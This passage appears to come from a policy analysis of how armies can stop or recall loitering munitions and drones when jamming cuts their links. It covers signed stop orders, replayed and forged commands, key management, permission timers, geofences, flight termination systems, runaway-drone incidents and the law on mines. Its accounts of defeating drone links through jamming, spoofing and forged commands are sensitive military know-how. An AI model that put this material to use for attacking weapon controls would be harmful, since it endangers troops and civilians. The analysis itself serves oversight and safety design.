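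Under continuous jamming, the crew's order, first sent 18.5 minutes into the flight, may never get through. In that case, the munition searches for another 21.5 minutes and covers 43 km. A slow warning can be just as bad. If it took 27 minutes to arrive, as it did in the coalition's mistaken attack near Deir ez-Zor, the crew would send the order at about the time the munition ran out of power.

### What jamming has done in Ukraine

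The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on jammed links, although few figures separate jamming from other causes of failure. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, put the success rate of ordinary attack drones at around 10–20%, and that of drones with autonomous navigation at around 70–80%. Units could often destroy a target with one or two self-navigating drones instead of eight or nine ordinary ones.

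The study draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, and manufacturers have a reason to overstate how well their products perform. According to the study, autonomous navigation also removes the need for both a stable link and a highly skilled pilot, so jamming explains only part of the difference. Still, a gap this large would be hard to explain if jamming were a minor problem.

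Jamming can cut a drone's link, and it can also make some drones turn back. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, interviewed a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret", whose unit helps to protect Kyiv. When his unit jams Russian drones, some models fly on, while others return to the last place where they had a stable signal. If the unit stops jamming, a drone that turned back comes forward again. By switching the jammer on and off, the unit can keep such a drone circling until its fuel runs out.

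Secret also explained why raw power isn't always the best way to jam. If the drone's operator is listening to Eminem, he said, a very loud speaker may still leave some of the words audible. A second rapper at the same speed makes the two hard to tell apart. Jamming that resembles the genuine signal can disrupt a link more than the J/S formula predicts, and can also partly defeat spread-spectrum coding if the enemy has learned the pattern.

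Both sides have turned to drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (*20% to 70%*, 2026) reports that such drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth. The Kyiv Independent, however, found in the spring that Ukraine relied on cable far less than Russia did. The National Guard may be unusual, or Ukrainian practice may have changed over the summer.

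Cable is expensive and heavy. The price of a 50 km spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a whole radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. But cable gives the pilot a "way better" connection than radio, according to a speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* who was discussing drones that carry 40–50 km of it.

An intact cable is the best way to send a stop order and receive confirmation. But it doesn't suit the hypothetical munition, which would reach the end of a 50 km spool after 25 minutes. As the munition circled, it would drape the cable over trees and its own earlier path. Cable works best for a drone that a pilot flies directly to a target, and that pilot can already turn the drone away.

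The other response to jamming is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. A Ukrainian pilot called Mex described a 20 km strike on what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it" (Reuters, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). The makers of Russia's Tyuvik, a light attack drone that went into serial production in 2025, say it can also strike on its own after an operator has chosen the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

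With this kind of guidance, a drone is out of reach of a stop order only briefly. CSIS reported that Ukrainian drones locked on to targets from about 1 km away on average in combat, and from up to 2 km in ideal conditions. At the hypothetical munition's speed, covering that distance takes 30 to 60 seconds, during which nobody can call off the attack. Someone could still walk into the blast area in that time, but the person who chose the target saw it less than a minute earlier.

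Longer-range drones depend more on their links. On 14 October 2026, restrictions on SpaceX's military satellite service disrupted Ukrainian strikes far behind the front. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) cites figures from an open-source research group showing that recorded hits on Russian equipment that day were 71% below the previous month's average. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones in the first night. The provider's restrictions caused the disruption, but jamming that cuts a drone off from its pilot has much the same effect. If the group counted hits from drone footage, the true fall may have been smaller, since the footage depends on the same links.

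Kuragina concludes that Ukraine's most realistic alternative is a mix of different links and more autonomous drones. Other armies will probably decide the same. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary", but autonomy at least gives the enemy no link to attack.

### Autonomy for the places where links fail

Jamming makes autonomy attractive, but it also blocks stop orders. A jamming-to-signal ratio of 30 dB is a strong reason to buy a munition that can find its own targets, but an ordinary radio could not recall the munition through that jamming. CSIS described a policy in Ukraine under which people still decide whether to attack and operators can override autonomous functions, but the override works only while the operator has a link to the weapon.

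Jamming that prevents remote piloting may still let a stop order through, because the order needs a much less capable link. A munition searching for its own targets where video is impossible could still receive a short, slow, heavily coded message. The receiver would not have to transmit, so it would not give away the munition's position, but the crew would get no confirmation.

It is less certain that armies will pay for such a receiver, which adds weight and cost, takes time to test, and does not help the munition hit its target. Once a munition no longer needs a pilot, its manufacturer may be inclined to leave out the radio. A contract requirement would probably be more effective than a general principle that it should be possible to deactivate systems, because a company can price a receiver that works at a J/S of 30 dB and an army can test it.

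### False orders and replayed orders

An enemy can easily defeat a munition that obeys every stop order it receives. Secret's unit sends Russian drones false commands "while pretending to be the original operator". For a time it used a reconnect command that made a drone disconnect from its real controller, fail to reconnect and fall to the ground. That command was not a stop order, so a force that protects only its stop orders leaves its drones open to attack through other commands.

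Many cheap drones have little protection against forged commands. Their autopilots commonly use MAVLink, a message format that the two leading open-source autopilots share. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) explains that version 1 has no authentication, so anyone who can transmit on the right frequency can insert commands. Version 2 supports message signing but does not require it.

To sign a message under version 2, the control station runs the message and a secret key through a mathematical function, which produces a short tag. The drone holds the same key and repeats the calculation. If its tag matches the one it received, the message came from someone with the key and nobody altered it on the way. Without the key, an enemy cannot work out the right tag for a new message.

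The enemy can record a genuine message and broadcast it again later. Encryption does not prevent this, because the enemy needn't understand a message to repeat it. Replaying a deactivation order to a munition that has already shut down does nothing, but an abort order ends only one attack, so the enemy could record one and replay it every time the munition began to dive. The most dangerous message to replay would be an order to resume the mission, which could restart a munition that its crew had just stopped.

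The usual protection against replayed orders is to number the messages, so that the munition rejects any number it has already received, or to timestamp them. Numbers are simpler, but the control station must never lose count. If a backup station takes over after shellfire and starts from an old number, the munition will reject its orders. Timestamps need clocks that agree, and a munition that gets its time from satellite navigation may have the wrong time if the enemy is spoofing that signal. In a third method, the munition sends a fresh random number for the station to sign. This needs a working link in both directions, so it fails when jamming blocks either one.

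A force should probably have its munitions accept doubtful stop orders. Accepting a deactivation order that is a minute old does little harm, but rejecting a genuine one because the munition's clock is two seconds off could kill people. The munition can still apply much stricter checks to orders to attack or resume.

### Keys for thousands of cheap drones

Someone also has to load the keys into the drones. OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw, cites an estimate that one Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred small piloted attack drones a month and needs about 2,500. If every drone had its own key, a fully supplied brigade would have to load and record more than 80 keys a day.

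Signing in MAVLink 2 requires every device in a network to share one key, so a single captured drone could let the enemy forge orders to all the others. Capture is common because attack drones often crash in enemy territory, and one that circles until its fuel runs out may come down in fairly good condition. According to CSIS, an adversary can copy a hardware design within weeks, which is why Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on board. Encryption also slows down anyone trying to read the keys, but it cannot hide them perfectly because the drone must be able to use them.

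If each drone has its own key, a stolen key compromises only that drone. But the control station must then keep track of which key belongs to which drone, and a clerical mistake could leave a munition in the air that nobody can stop. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025), a survey of drone security, describes a server that keeps a database of authorised drones and their keys. This works well at a depot before launch, but a munition in a jammed area cannot reach the server, so it must already carry everything it needs to check an order. The database would also be a very attractive target for theft, because it holds the keys to every authorised drone.

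Public-key signatures avoid much of this. The control station signs with a private key that never leaves it, and each munition carries only the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. An enemy who took apart 1,000 munitions still could not forge an order. If each order specifies which munition it is for, all the munitions can carry the same public key, which suits mass production.

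These signatures take longer to compute and send. *TBRD* (2025) timed signatures on the identity messages that civilian drones broadcast to people nearby, not on stop orders. Signing a message took 1.2 seconds with an ordinary digital signature and 10 milliseconds with a method called TESLA. The system also created new keys for each mission inside a protected part of a phone's processor, so stolen keys would soon be useless.

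In TESLA, the sender tags each message with a secret key and reveals that key a little later, when it is too late to forge a message with it. Receivers check the revealed key against a value they got before the mission. This is efficient for a drone that broadcasts constantly, but poorly suited to a stop order under jamming, because both the order and the later key have to get through. When the whole stop takes ten minutes, 1.2 seconds is trivial. A typical 512-bit signature would add about half a second more at 1,000 bits a second, so ordinary signatures look like the better choice.

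### The argument over destroying nuclear missiles in flight

The United States faced the same dilemma decades ago with nuclear missiles. Its test missiles usually carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by remote control if the missile went off course. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, refused to put these explosives on operational missiles because it feared the Soviet Union would find a way to detonate them all in flight. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes this account by the writer Eric Schlosser, along with a warning from the command's General Power that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would create a "fail-disable potential" for enemy agents.

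Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued for such a system anyway. In a 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow had promised that after an accidental or unauthorised launch, the side whose weapon it was would try to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Frankel (1990) pointed out in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that neither side could keep that promise for a missile in flight without a way to destroy it. He looked for an official American study of the idea and found none.

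Under Frankel's plan, satellites or radar would detect the launch, a control centre would decide whether to abort, and a satellite would send the missile a coded signal. Disarming the warhead would be simplest, but the country under threat would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. That country needed confirmation as well as the sender, so Frankel wanted an explosion in space that it could observe. A cruise missile could instead disarm itself, turn towards an empty stretch of ocean, and climb until the other side's radar could see it.

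Only people with the authority to launch could order the destruction. If a president delegated the power to launch, the president also had to delegate the power to destroy to the same level. This is nearly the opposite of the abort rule in close air support, but the difference makes sense because a mistaken order to destroy a nuclear force could leave a country without its deterrent.

One of Frankel's answers to the fear of stolen codes was to make the destruct code a random 32-bit number stored in the missile, so an enemy could not deduce it from other messages. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, so if the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random would have about one chance in 43 million of finding it.

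The missile and the control centre would also change the code regularly. To send a new code safely, the missile would combine it with a secret random key that the centre also held. In Frankel's version, each digit of the result is 1 where the code and the key match and 0 where they differ. For example, the code 011010 and the key 110110 give 010011, which is useless to an eavesdropper without the key. The centre combines 010011 with its copy of the key in the same way to recover 011010.

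Guessing and eavesdropping were easier to guard against than a spy stealing the codes. Frankel proposed storing the codes at separate sites, so that no single theft would expose much of the force, and splitting individual codes so that several sites had to cooperate to use one. His last safeguard was a second code that would permanently switch off a missile's destruct system, so that even the genuine destruct code would no longer work. A president could send this second code after irrevocably deciding on nuclear war.

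This is a good reply to Strategic Air Command's objection, at least for nuclear missiles. A destruct system matters most in peacetime or a crisis, when a launch is most likely to be a mistake. In an all-out war a country could give it up. The reply is less convincing on reliability. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they worried about extra complexity in their weapons, and a second code adds complexity. An enemy who stole the second code could use it to stop the owner from bringing down a missile, though not to bring one down.

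Frankel's last safeguard does not apply to loitering munitions, because armies use them in war and want to be able to stop them throughout it. But the stakes are much lower. If the enemy steals codes and brings down 30 munitions, the army loses those 30 and changes its codes. The fear that one secret could disable a whole force is still reasonable for a very large fleet, but giving each munition its own code addresses most of it.

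A short random code for each munition would suit this job well if the limit on attempts were changed. The code is quick to send, needs no reply, and is useless to replay once the munition is down. But under the current limit, an enemy could broadcast 100 wrong codes, after which the munition would ignore the right one. Frankel's missiles would have listened only at secret times and on secret frequencies, but an enemy who faces the same type of munition every day has much longer to discover those times and frequencies.

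It would be better to limit how many codes a munition checks each second. At ten a second, an enemy could make 24,000 guesses in 40 minutes. With 32-bit codes, the chance of a correct guess is about one in 180,000 for a single munition, but about one in 180 for at least one munition in a fleet of 1,000. A 64-bit code makes the chance negligible even for the fleet, and takes about 0.03 seconds longer to send at 1,000 bits a second.

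Jamming is a much bigger problem for munitions than for Frankel's missiles, because a loitering munition may well be near a jammer, while a warhead high above the Earth is not. Frankel calculated that a satellite 36,000 km up could send 50 different codes, six times each, in ten minutes with a transmitter of only 12 W. He allowed for noise in the receiver but not for jamming. At the same receiver, the signal from a 100 W jammer 2 km away would be more than 20 million times as strong as the satellite's, a difference of about 74 dB.

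Frankel also considered whether a president who could destroy missiles in flight might "play chicken" with them, and thought it unrealistic. The temptation is easier to imagine for a junior commander with a loitering munition. If he isn't sure whether a village is empty, he may launch anyway and count on calling the munition back if someone sees people there. If there is a jammer near the village, he should decide whether to launch as if no later order will reach the munition.

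## What the weapon does when no order arrives

If jamming blocks every order, the munition follows the lost-link behaviour that its designers or crew programmed before launch. It may fly home, circle, land, carry on with the mission, disarm itself or self-destruct. This setting may then be the only control the unit still has over the munition.

A munition can infer a broken link only from how long it has received nothing. The U.S. Air Force's *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* sets the limit for the Shadow reconnaissance drone at 15 seconds without a signal. The hypothetical munition would fly 500 m in that time. A much shorter limit could trigger the fallback whenever a hill briefly blocked the signal.

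This method works only if the control station transmits regularly, which risks revealing its position to the enemy. Otherwise, the munition cannot distinguish jamming from a crew that has nothing to send. If only the link from the munition back to the station fails, the munition still receives the station's signals and flies on as normal, but the crew can no longer see what it is doing.

### Return to base

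The most common response to a lost link is to fly home automatically, according to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2017). To do this, the drone needs to know its position and have enough fuel and somewhere to land. If the hypothetical munition is searching 25 km from the nearest safe landing site, the trip back takes 12.5 minutes, so it has to turn back within 27.5 minutes of launch. If the link fails later than that, it needs another fallback. Many munitions cannot land at all, and troops may not want one with a live warhead flying towards them.

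If the enemy also jams satellite navigation, the munition can estimate its position from its speed, heading and flight time, but the error grows as it flies. A three-degree heading error puts it 1.3 km off course after 25 km. Spoofing could be worse, because a false position might bring the munition down among enemy troops or send it over a town. An enemy can also exploit the return, as the Ukrainian unit near Kyiv does by switching its jammer on and off until the drones run out of fuel.

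Sometimes the drone doesn't return. Rob Mark's *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?* describes a US Army Shadow that failed to fly home in late January 2017. The wreck turned up in remote mountains with no sign of fire, so StrategyPage inferred that the drone had kept flying until its fuel ran out. A Shadow weighs about 200 kg, so even without a warhead it could kill someone when it falls.

### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

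On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that its software should have flown it back to base, but it veered northwest. It flew 23 miles (37 km) and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators then switched to another control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter safely. A Navy spokesman told CBS News that the helicopter had been about 40 miles from the city.

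The Navy found a software anomaly that had let the Fire Scout helicopter depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a command apparently arrived just as the helicopter was about to start its lost-link routine, and cancelled the routine. If so, the crew unknowingly disabled the safeguard with an ordinary command. The Fire Scout fleet had flown about 1,000 hours by then, and the fault may have gone unnoticed because it required such exact timing. Testers would probably have missed it if they cut the link only in steady flight, with no other command on its way.

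Two other safeguards worked. The helicopter's transponder alerted air traffic controllers that the aircraft had lost communications, and the second control station got through to it. Neither would help as much in combat, because a weapon over enemy territory would not normally broadcast its position, and jamming that blocked one station could well block the other.

According to FlightGlobal, the Navy restricted Fire Scout operations while it corrected the software, and flights resumed on 10 October with new operating procedures. The Register notes that drones routinely lose their links and that serious consequences are rare. Accidents like this one therefore help show how the fallback can fail, but they are weaker evidence of how often it fails.

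### Circling and landing

After 15 seconds without a signal, the Shadow drone flies to a holding point that its crew chose before launch and circles there. If the link has not returned after an hour, the drone stops its engine and comes down by parachute. The parachute works only between 500 and 2,000 feet (about 150 to 600 m) above the ground, so the drone has to hold a suitable height.

Circling gives the crew time to restore the link, but it makes the drone an easy target and can last only as long as the fuel, which might be 40 minutes for a munition. The drone should also avoid circling where it lost the link. In the earlier jamming example, the munition was 20 km from its control station and 2 km from the jammer, and the jamming was 30 dB stronger than the order. If it flew 10 km back towards the station, which would take five minutes, the jamming would be only about 8 dB stronger, and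 an order might then get through.

A munition that circles while it searches for targets is still carrying out its mission, so a holding pattern protects civilians only if targeting is off. The pattern is also unreliable when satellite navigation is jammed, because the munition can keep turning at a steady rate but drifts with the wind. A 20 km/h wind would carry it 5 km in 15 minutes.

Landing suits helicopter-type drones, which can descend almost anywhere. The drone usually lands when its battery is low or it has received no signal for a long time. A vertical descent needs a height sensor and clear ground but hardly any navigation, so it still works without satellite signals. However, the drone may come down on a road or a roof, and the enemy may collect it with its warhead. A fixed-wing munition would need a parachute or a long stretch of open ground.

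Losing the control link can endanger a drone even after it has touched down. In August 2023, an MQ-9, a large American drone that can carry missiles, lost the signal from its control station seconds after a normal touchdown. Its software switched to an automatic routine for handling a lost link at high speed. Nobody was hurt, but the U.S. Air Force valued the resulting loss at $21.5 million.

### Carrying on with the mission

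A weapon can also continue its mission after losing the link. It needs only the navigation, power and target recognition that the mission already required. If satellite navigation also fails, the weapon may search the wrong area.

Continuing without orders can also leave an existing error uncorrected. Air Force Special Operations Command investigated another MQ-9 accident, in which the drone lost its link during take-off while it had a bias to the left. Its software continues a take-off automatically if the drone is moving faster than 50 knots and receives no signal from the pilot. Nobody could correct the bias, so the drone ran off the runway, hit a sign and burned.

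The military case for letting a weapon continue without orders is still strong. If a weapon stops whenever it loses its link, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. Troops may be waiting for the munition to hit the vehicles firing at them, and they could die if it flies home.

The safety case for aborting when the link fails is that the judgment made at launch becomes more outdated every minute, and a crew that learns of a mistake can no longer correct it. A power fault or a damaged computer could also cut the link and disrupt target recognition at the same time, and the crew could not distinguish this from jamming.

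When no order arrives, continuing makes most sense if an operator has already chosen the target and the munition will reach it within a minute, while stopping makes most sense during an open-ended search. The same weapon can follow both rules by finishing an attack that an operator has approved but starting no new one. A 2012 clause in Directive 3000.09, since deleted, required something similar of semi-autonomous weapons on drones.

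### Disarming and self-destruction

A munition can disarm itself without knowing where it is, so it can still do so when satellite navigation is jammed. The safest design needs continuous power to keep the warhead armed, so a dead battery disarms it. If disarming requires a working computer to throw a switch, the fault that made the weapon dangerous may also keep it armed. Anyone who finds the munition on the ground has to treat it as live with either design.

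Disarming and circling are the only fallbacks that a munition can easily reverse in the air. If the link returns after the munition disarms, the crew can rearm it, so brief jamming interrupts the mission instead of ending it.

Self-destruction keeps a munition's software and explosive out of enemy hands, but it needs power, a working trigger and a detonator. The munition could use satellite navigation to fly to an empty field first, but it may explode over a village if satellite navigation is unavailable.

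The mechanism can also start by accident. In 2011, the Pentagon's testing office reported that a Fire Scout operator's headset wire had pressed the space bar and started the self-destruct procedure. The procedure had several more steps, which saved the helicopter, according to Fox News' *Single Keystroke Nearly Self-Destructs Unmanned Navy Copter*. Extra steps can guard against an operator's mistake, but they do not help if faulty software runs through all of them by itself.

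### How a permission timer works

A permission timer lets a weapon carry on through a short loss of contact but not a long one. For the hypothetical munition, a ten-minute timer could work as follows.

1. Before launch, the crew sets the time limit and what the munition will do when it expires.
2. At launch, the munition starts a ten-minute countdown on its own clock, which needs no satellite signal.
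3. The control station sends a signed permission every few seconds. Each has a new number, to guard against replays.
4. When the munition receives a valid permission, it resets the countdown to ten minutes.
5. If the crew wants to stop the munition, it sends a stop order and also stops sending permissions.
6. If the countdown reaches zero, the munition carries out the action that the crew set, such as disarming and flying to a holding point.

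Jamming can block the stop order in step 5, but it cannot supply the permissions the crew is withholding. If the jamming continues, a munition with a timer stops when the timer runs out, while one without a timer can go on attacking.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that civilians enter the search area 10 minutes after launch and the crew first tries to stop the munition at minute 18.5. If continuous jamming began at minute 12, the last permission arrived then and the timer expires at minute 22. The munition flies 7 km after the crew's first attempt, instead of 43 km. If the jamming began at minute 18, the timer expires at minute 28 and the munition flies 19 km after the attempt.

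The timer should run on a circuit separate from the main software. Otherwise, if the software freezes during a search, the countdown might freeze too.

### Choosing the time limit

At 120 km/h, a munition with a ten-minute timer can fly up to 20 km unsupervised, and it could cover that distance by circling one village.

A shorter limit reduces that distance but ends more missions in which nothing was wrong. Suppose link outages last five minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so short outages are common and long ones increasingly rare. The chance that an outage lasts longer than t minutes is then e^(−t/5). For ten minutes, this is e^(−2), or about 13.5%.

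| Time limit | Longest unsupervised flight | Outages that outlast the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4 km | 67% |
| 5 minutes | 10 km | 37% |
| 10 minutes | 20 km | 13.5% |
| 15 minutes | 30 km | 5% |
| 20 minutes | 40 km | 2% |

Each 3.5 minutes added to the time limit halves the share of outages that end a sound mission and adds 7 km of unsupervised flight. The percentages apply to each outage. With a ten-minute limit, if a munition has three outages, all early enough for the timer to run out, the chance that at least one ends the mission is about 35%.

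Outages caused by jamming may not follow this distribution. Suppose hills cause half of all outages, with an average length of two minutes, and jammers that never switch off cause the other half. A ten-minute timer would then end the mission in slightly over 50% of outages, and a 20-minute timer in almost exactly 50%. Doubling the limit could add as much as 20 km of unsupervised flight and would save almost no missions. An army therefore needs to measure real outages before it can set the limit sensibly.

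An enemy who knows about the timer can stop the weapon by jamming it for long enough. If each jammer covered a circle 5.6 km across, as in the Ukrainian estimate for Russia's Starlink jammers, the enemy would need about four in a row to jam a passing munition for ten minutes of flight. One jammer could be enough against a munition that searches a small area. Keeping the time limit secret would help only a little, because the enemy could leave the jammer on.

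It would be more useful to reduce what is lost when the timer expires. If the munition disarms, moves out of the jamming and resumes only when it receives new permission, the enemy's jamming delays it rather than causing its destruction. Troops under attack may still find that delay unacceptable. A commander could reasonably choose a longer limit over open sea, where few civilians are likely to appear, than over farmland.

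### Geographic limits

A geographic limit keeps a weapon inside a boundary that its crew sets before launch. The weapon repeatedly compares its position with the boundary, and turns back, disarms or ends its flight if it crosses. The Shadow drone, for example, can deploy its parachute if it leaves its area and the operator cannot intervene. The limit works without a radio link, so jamming the link does not affect it.

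Jamming satellite navigation reduces the area a munition can search while being sure of staying inside its assigned boundary. Suppose the search area is a square 6 km on each side, and the munition's estimate of its position may be wrong by up to 1 km. To be sure of staying inside, it has to keep 1 km away from every edge, which leaves a square 4 km on each side. The usable area shrinks from 36 to 16 square km, and shrinks further as the error grows.

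Spoofing can defeat the boundary completely. An enemy could make the munition's computer place it inside the area after it had left, or place it outside and so trigger its self-destruct mechanism. A timer does not have this weakness because it needs only a clock, so a munition should have both a boundary and a timer. It could also switch to a shorter time limit whenever its satellite navigation became unreliable.

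### Flight termination on test ranges

Test ranges require a flight termination system, which ends a flight by cutting thrust, opening a parachute or firing an explosive charge. The system is separate equipment, so stopping the vehicle does not depend on the vehicle's own software. A range safety officer is responsible for keeping the vehicle inside the safe area and deciding when to end the flight. This makes it clear who may give the order, which Directive 3000.09 does not.

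The main American rulebook is RCC 319, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025). It covers termination by radio command, by autonomous onboard units, and by automatic systems that act if parts of a vehicle separate by accident. Engineers must analyse the radio link and look for any single fault that could disable the termination system. The standard's recommended technical solutions become contractually binding once the range has adapted them to a particular vehicle.

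Components must reach a reliability of 99.9% with 95% confidence, which is a very demanding standard for a cheap weapon. To demonstrate it by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row, because a component that failed slightly more than once in 1,000 uses would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

Combat weapons often lack a flight termination system, and cost is probably only part of the reason. The equipment takes up weight and space, which are scarce in a 15 kg munition. It is also harder to use in combat than on a test range, which has certified transmitters and can keep people out of the area below. A combat unit faces jamming and may not know who is underneath. Armies also worry that an enemy could trigger the system, a concern Strategic Air Command had about its nuclear missiles. Even NATO's airworthiness standard for larger drones does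 not require one.

A flight termination system can also fire by accident. NASA (2023) describes flight termination as "fail-destruct" rather than fail-safe. Commercial systems for uncrewed rockets guard mainly against a failure to fire, and lack the protections against accidental firing that are usual on crewed spacecraft. For crewed flights, NASA requires that the system not fire even after two separate faults if firing would kill the crew. On a test range, an unnecessary explosion normally destroys one vehicle. An army that fitted the same equipment to 10,000 munitions would have to accept some losses from accidental firing or pay for more protection.

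A simpler system could cut the motor and disarm the warhead without exploding anything. An army could also leave the range's equipment in a new type of weapon for its first few months of operational use, when unknown faults are most likely, then remove it if the weapon proved reliable.

### The airship without batteries

On 28 October 2015, a US Army surveillance airship broke loose from its mooring at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. It was part of JLENS, a programme that used radars on tethered, unmanned airships to look for cruise missiles. The airship was neither armed nor autonomous, but it carried a device to bring it down automatically if it broke loose.

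Investigators found that a faulty pressure sensor started the accident. The tail fins lost pressure, and the airship became unstable and broke its tether (Defense News' *After Blimp's Wild Ride, JLENS Program Will Fly Again, NORAD Says* (2016)). Because of the faulty sensor, fans that should have restored the pressure did not start, and gusts of up to 69 mph (111 km/h) bent the fins. FighterSweep's *Pentagon* (2016) adds that the sequence took 13 hours and that the ground crew failed to detect or correct the problem. Yet the control equipment had recorded multiple warnings, according to the U.S. Army's *Limited Use Safety Accident Investigation Report* (2017).

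The airship drifted for about four hours, trailing 6,700 feet (2 km) of cable that hit power lines. The local electricity company said the same day that 20,000 people had lost power (Los Angeles Times' *Runaway blimp crash-lands after wild chase by F-16s* (2015)), and FighterSweep later put the number at 35,000. A military spokesman told WBUR (2015) that two F-16 fighters followed the airship, but nobody could steer it by remote control. It came down in woods in northeast Pennsylvania at about 4 p.m., according to NORAD's *Detached Military Aerostat Lands* (2015). State troopers then shot at it to let out the remaining gas.

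The deflation device should have brought the airship down within two miles (3 km). POGO's *The JLENS* recounts that officials had told Maryland's emergency agency that the Federal Aviation Administration required the device. But nobody had installed its batteries, a military spokesman said in Burns's *Pentagon supports restarting tests involving runaway blimp* (2016). The Army's report mentions three other emergency batteries, which powered the airship's blowers. The last pictures showed the blowers still running. The airship therefore seems to have had emergency power for the blowers, which kept it inflated, but not for the deflation device.

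The investigators blamed a combination of design, human error and procedures. A designer could prevent this failure in a munition by wiring the warhead so it cannot arm unless the stop mechanism has a charged battery. A checklist would be cheaper, but a crew in a hurry can skip it.

### Rules for mines and torpedoes

Since 1907, naval law has had a rule about weapons that break loose. Hague Convention VIII of that year forbids anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break free of their moorings. Unanchored mines must become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them loses control of them, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed.

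The one-hour limit resembles a permission timer because it starts when control ends. In that hour, a mine in a current of 2 km/h drifts 2 km, a distance the hypothetical munition covers in one minute. A time limit for a fast weapon therefore has to be much shorter to give similar protection.

The convention had weak legal force. It applied only if every state in a war was a party, and the legal article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since. States without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The convention also excludes modern influence mines, which explode without contact when they sense a ship. The article still finds that the convention influenced customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

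The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), which covers mines on land, adds numerical reliability requirements, the strictest of which apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

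To meet both limits when 10% of the mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in only 1% of cases, because 1% of 10% is one in 1,000. This assumes that the two mechanisms fail independently. If one manufacturing error affects both, far more mines could stay dangerous.

The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. A mine built this way becomes harmless when its battery runs out. The device meant to bring down the JLENS airship needed batteries to work, so without them the airship kept flying. Designers of autonomous weapons would do well to make loss of power disable the weapon, as it does in the mine.

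These limits apply to a mine's design and construction, and performance in the field may be worse. States' annual reports under the protocol may describe steps taken to meet the technical requirements, but the protocol does not require states to count the mines that failed to self-destruct. The protocol let states postpone compliance for existing mines for up to nine years after it entered into force. Belarus made a declaration under this clause in 2004, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank.

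Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits unless they are in a marked, fenced and monitored area. The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines is much looser. It requires a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and sets no percentages or fixed number of days. States tried to agree on stricter rules, but in the 2006 talks the United Nations listed the mines' "active life" among the most controversial issues.

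Amended Protocol II's limits on self-destruction and deactivation may soon matter more. Tollefsen and Evans report in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* that five parties to the separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines have recently submitted withdrawals. Any of the five that remain in the protocol could use such mines again, but only within its limits.

The protocol does not cover a loitering munition in flight, because it defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground or another surface. But a drone that lost its link, landed beside a road and waited to explode when a vehicle passed could well meet the definition. Because it would target vehicles, it would probably fall under the looser rule, and its owner could argue that a self-destruct mechanism was not feasible.

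## Destroying a system that no longer obeys

If a weapon does not respond to orders and its fallback also fails, its owner can still shoot it down. This does not depend on the weapon's receiver, codes or software, so jamming or a software fault cannot prevent it. But another weapon must be close enough to attack in time, and the wreckage may fall on people or into enemy hands.

### The Reaper that flew towards Tajikistan

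On 13 September 2009, a pilot in the United States lost the satellite link to an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The aircraft had a wingspan of 66 feet (20 m) and carried Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace.

*View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, by Chivers, Gall and colleagues, describes what followed, based on leaked military reports. The pilot repeatedly tried to regain control of the $13 million Reaper. Commanders then ordered an F-15E fighter to shoot the drone down before it reached Tajikistan. Ground controllers picked an unpopulated area in northern Afghanistan, and the fighter fired a Sidewinder missile that destroyed the Reaper's engine. The satellite link then came back, too late to save the aircraft,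 but controllers could steer it and flew it into a remote mountainside at about 5:30 a.m. The Air Force received no reports of civilian injuries.

An Air Force spokesman said the order to fire came "only" after "exhausting all options" to regain control, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*. None of these accounts identifies the commander who gave the order or how long the drone flew without a link before the fighter fired.

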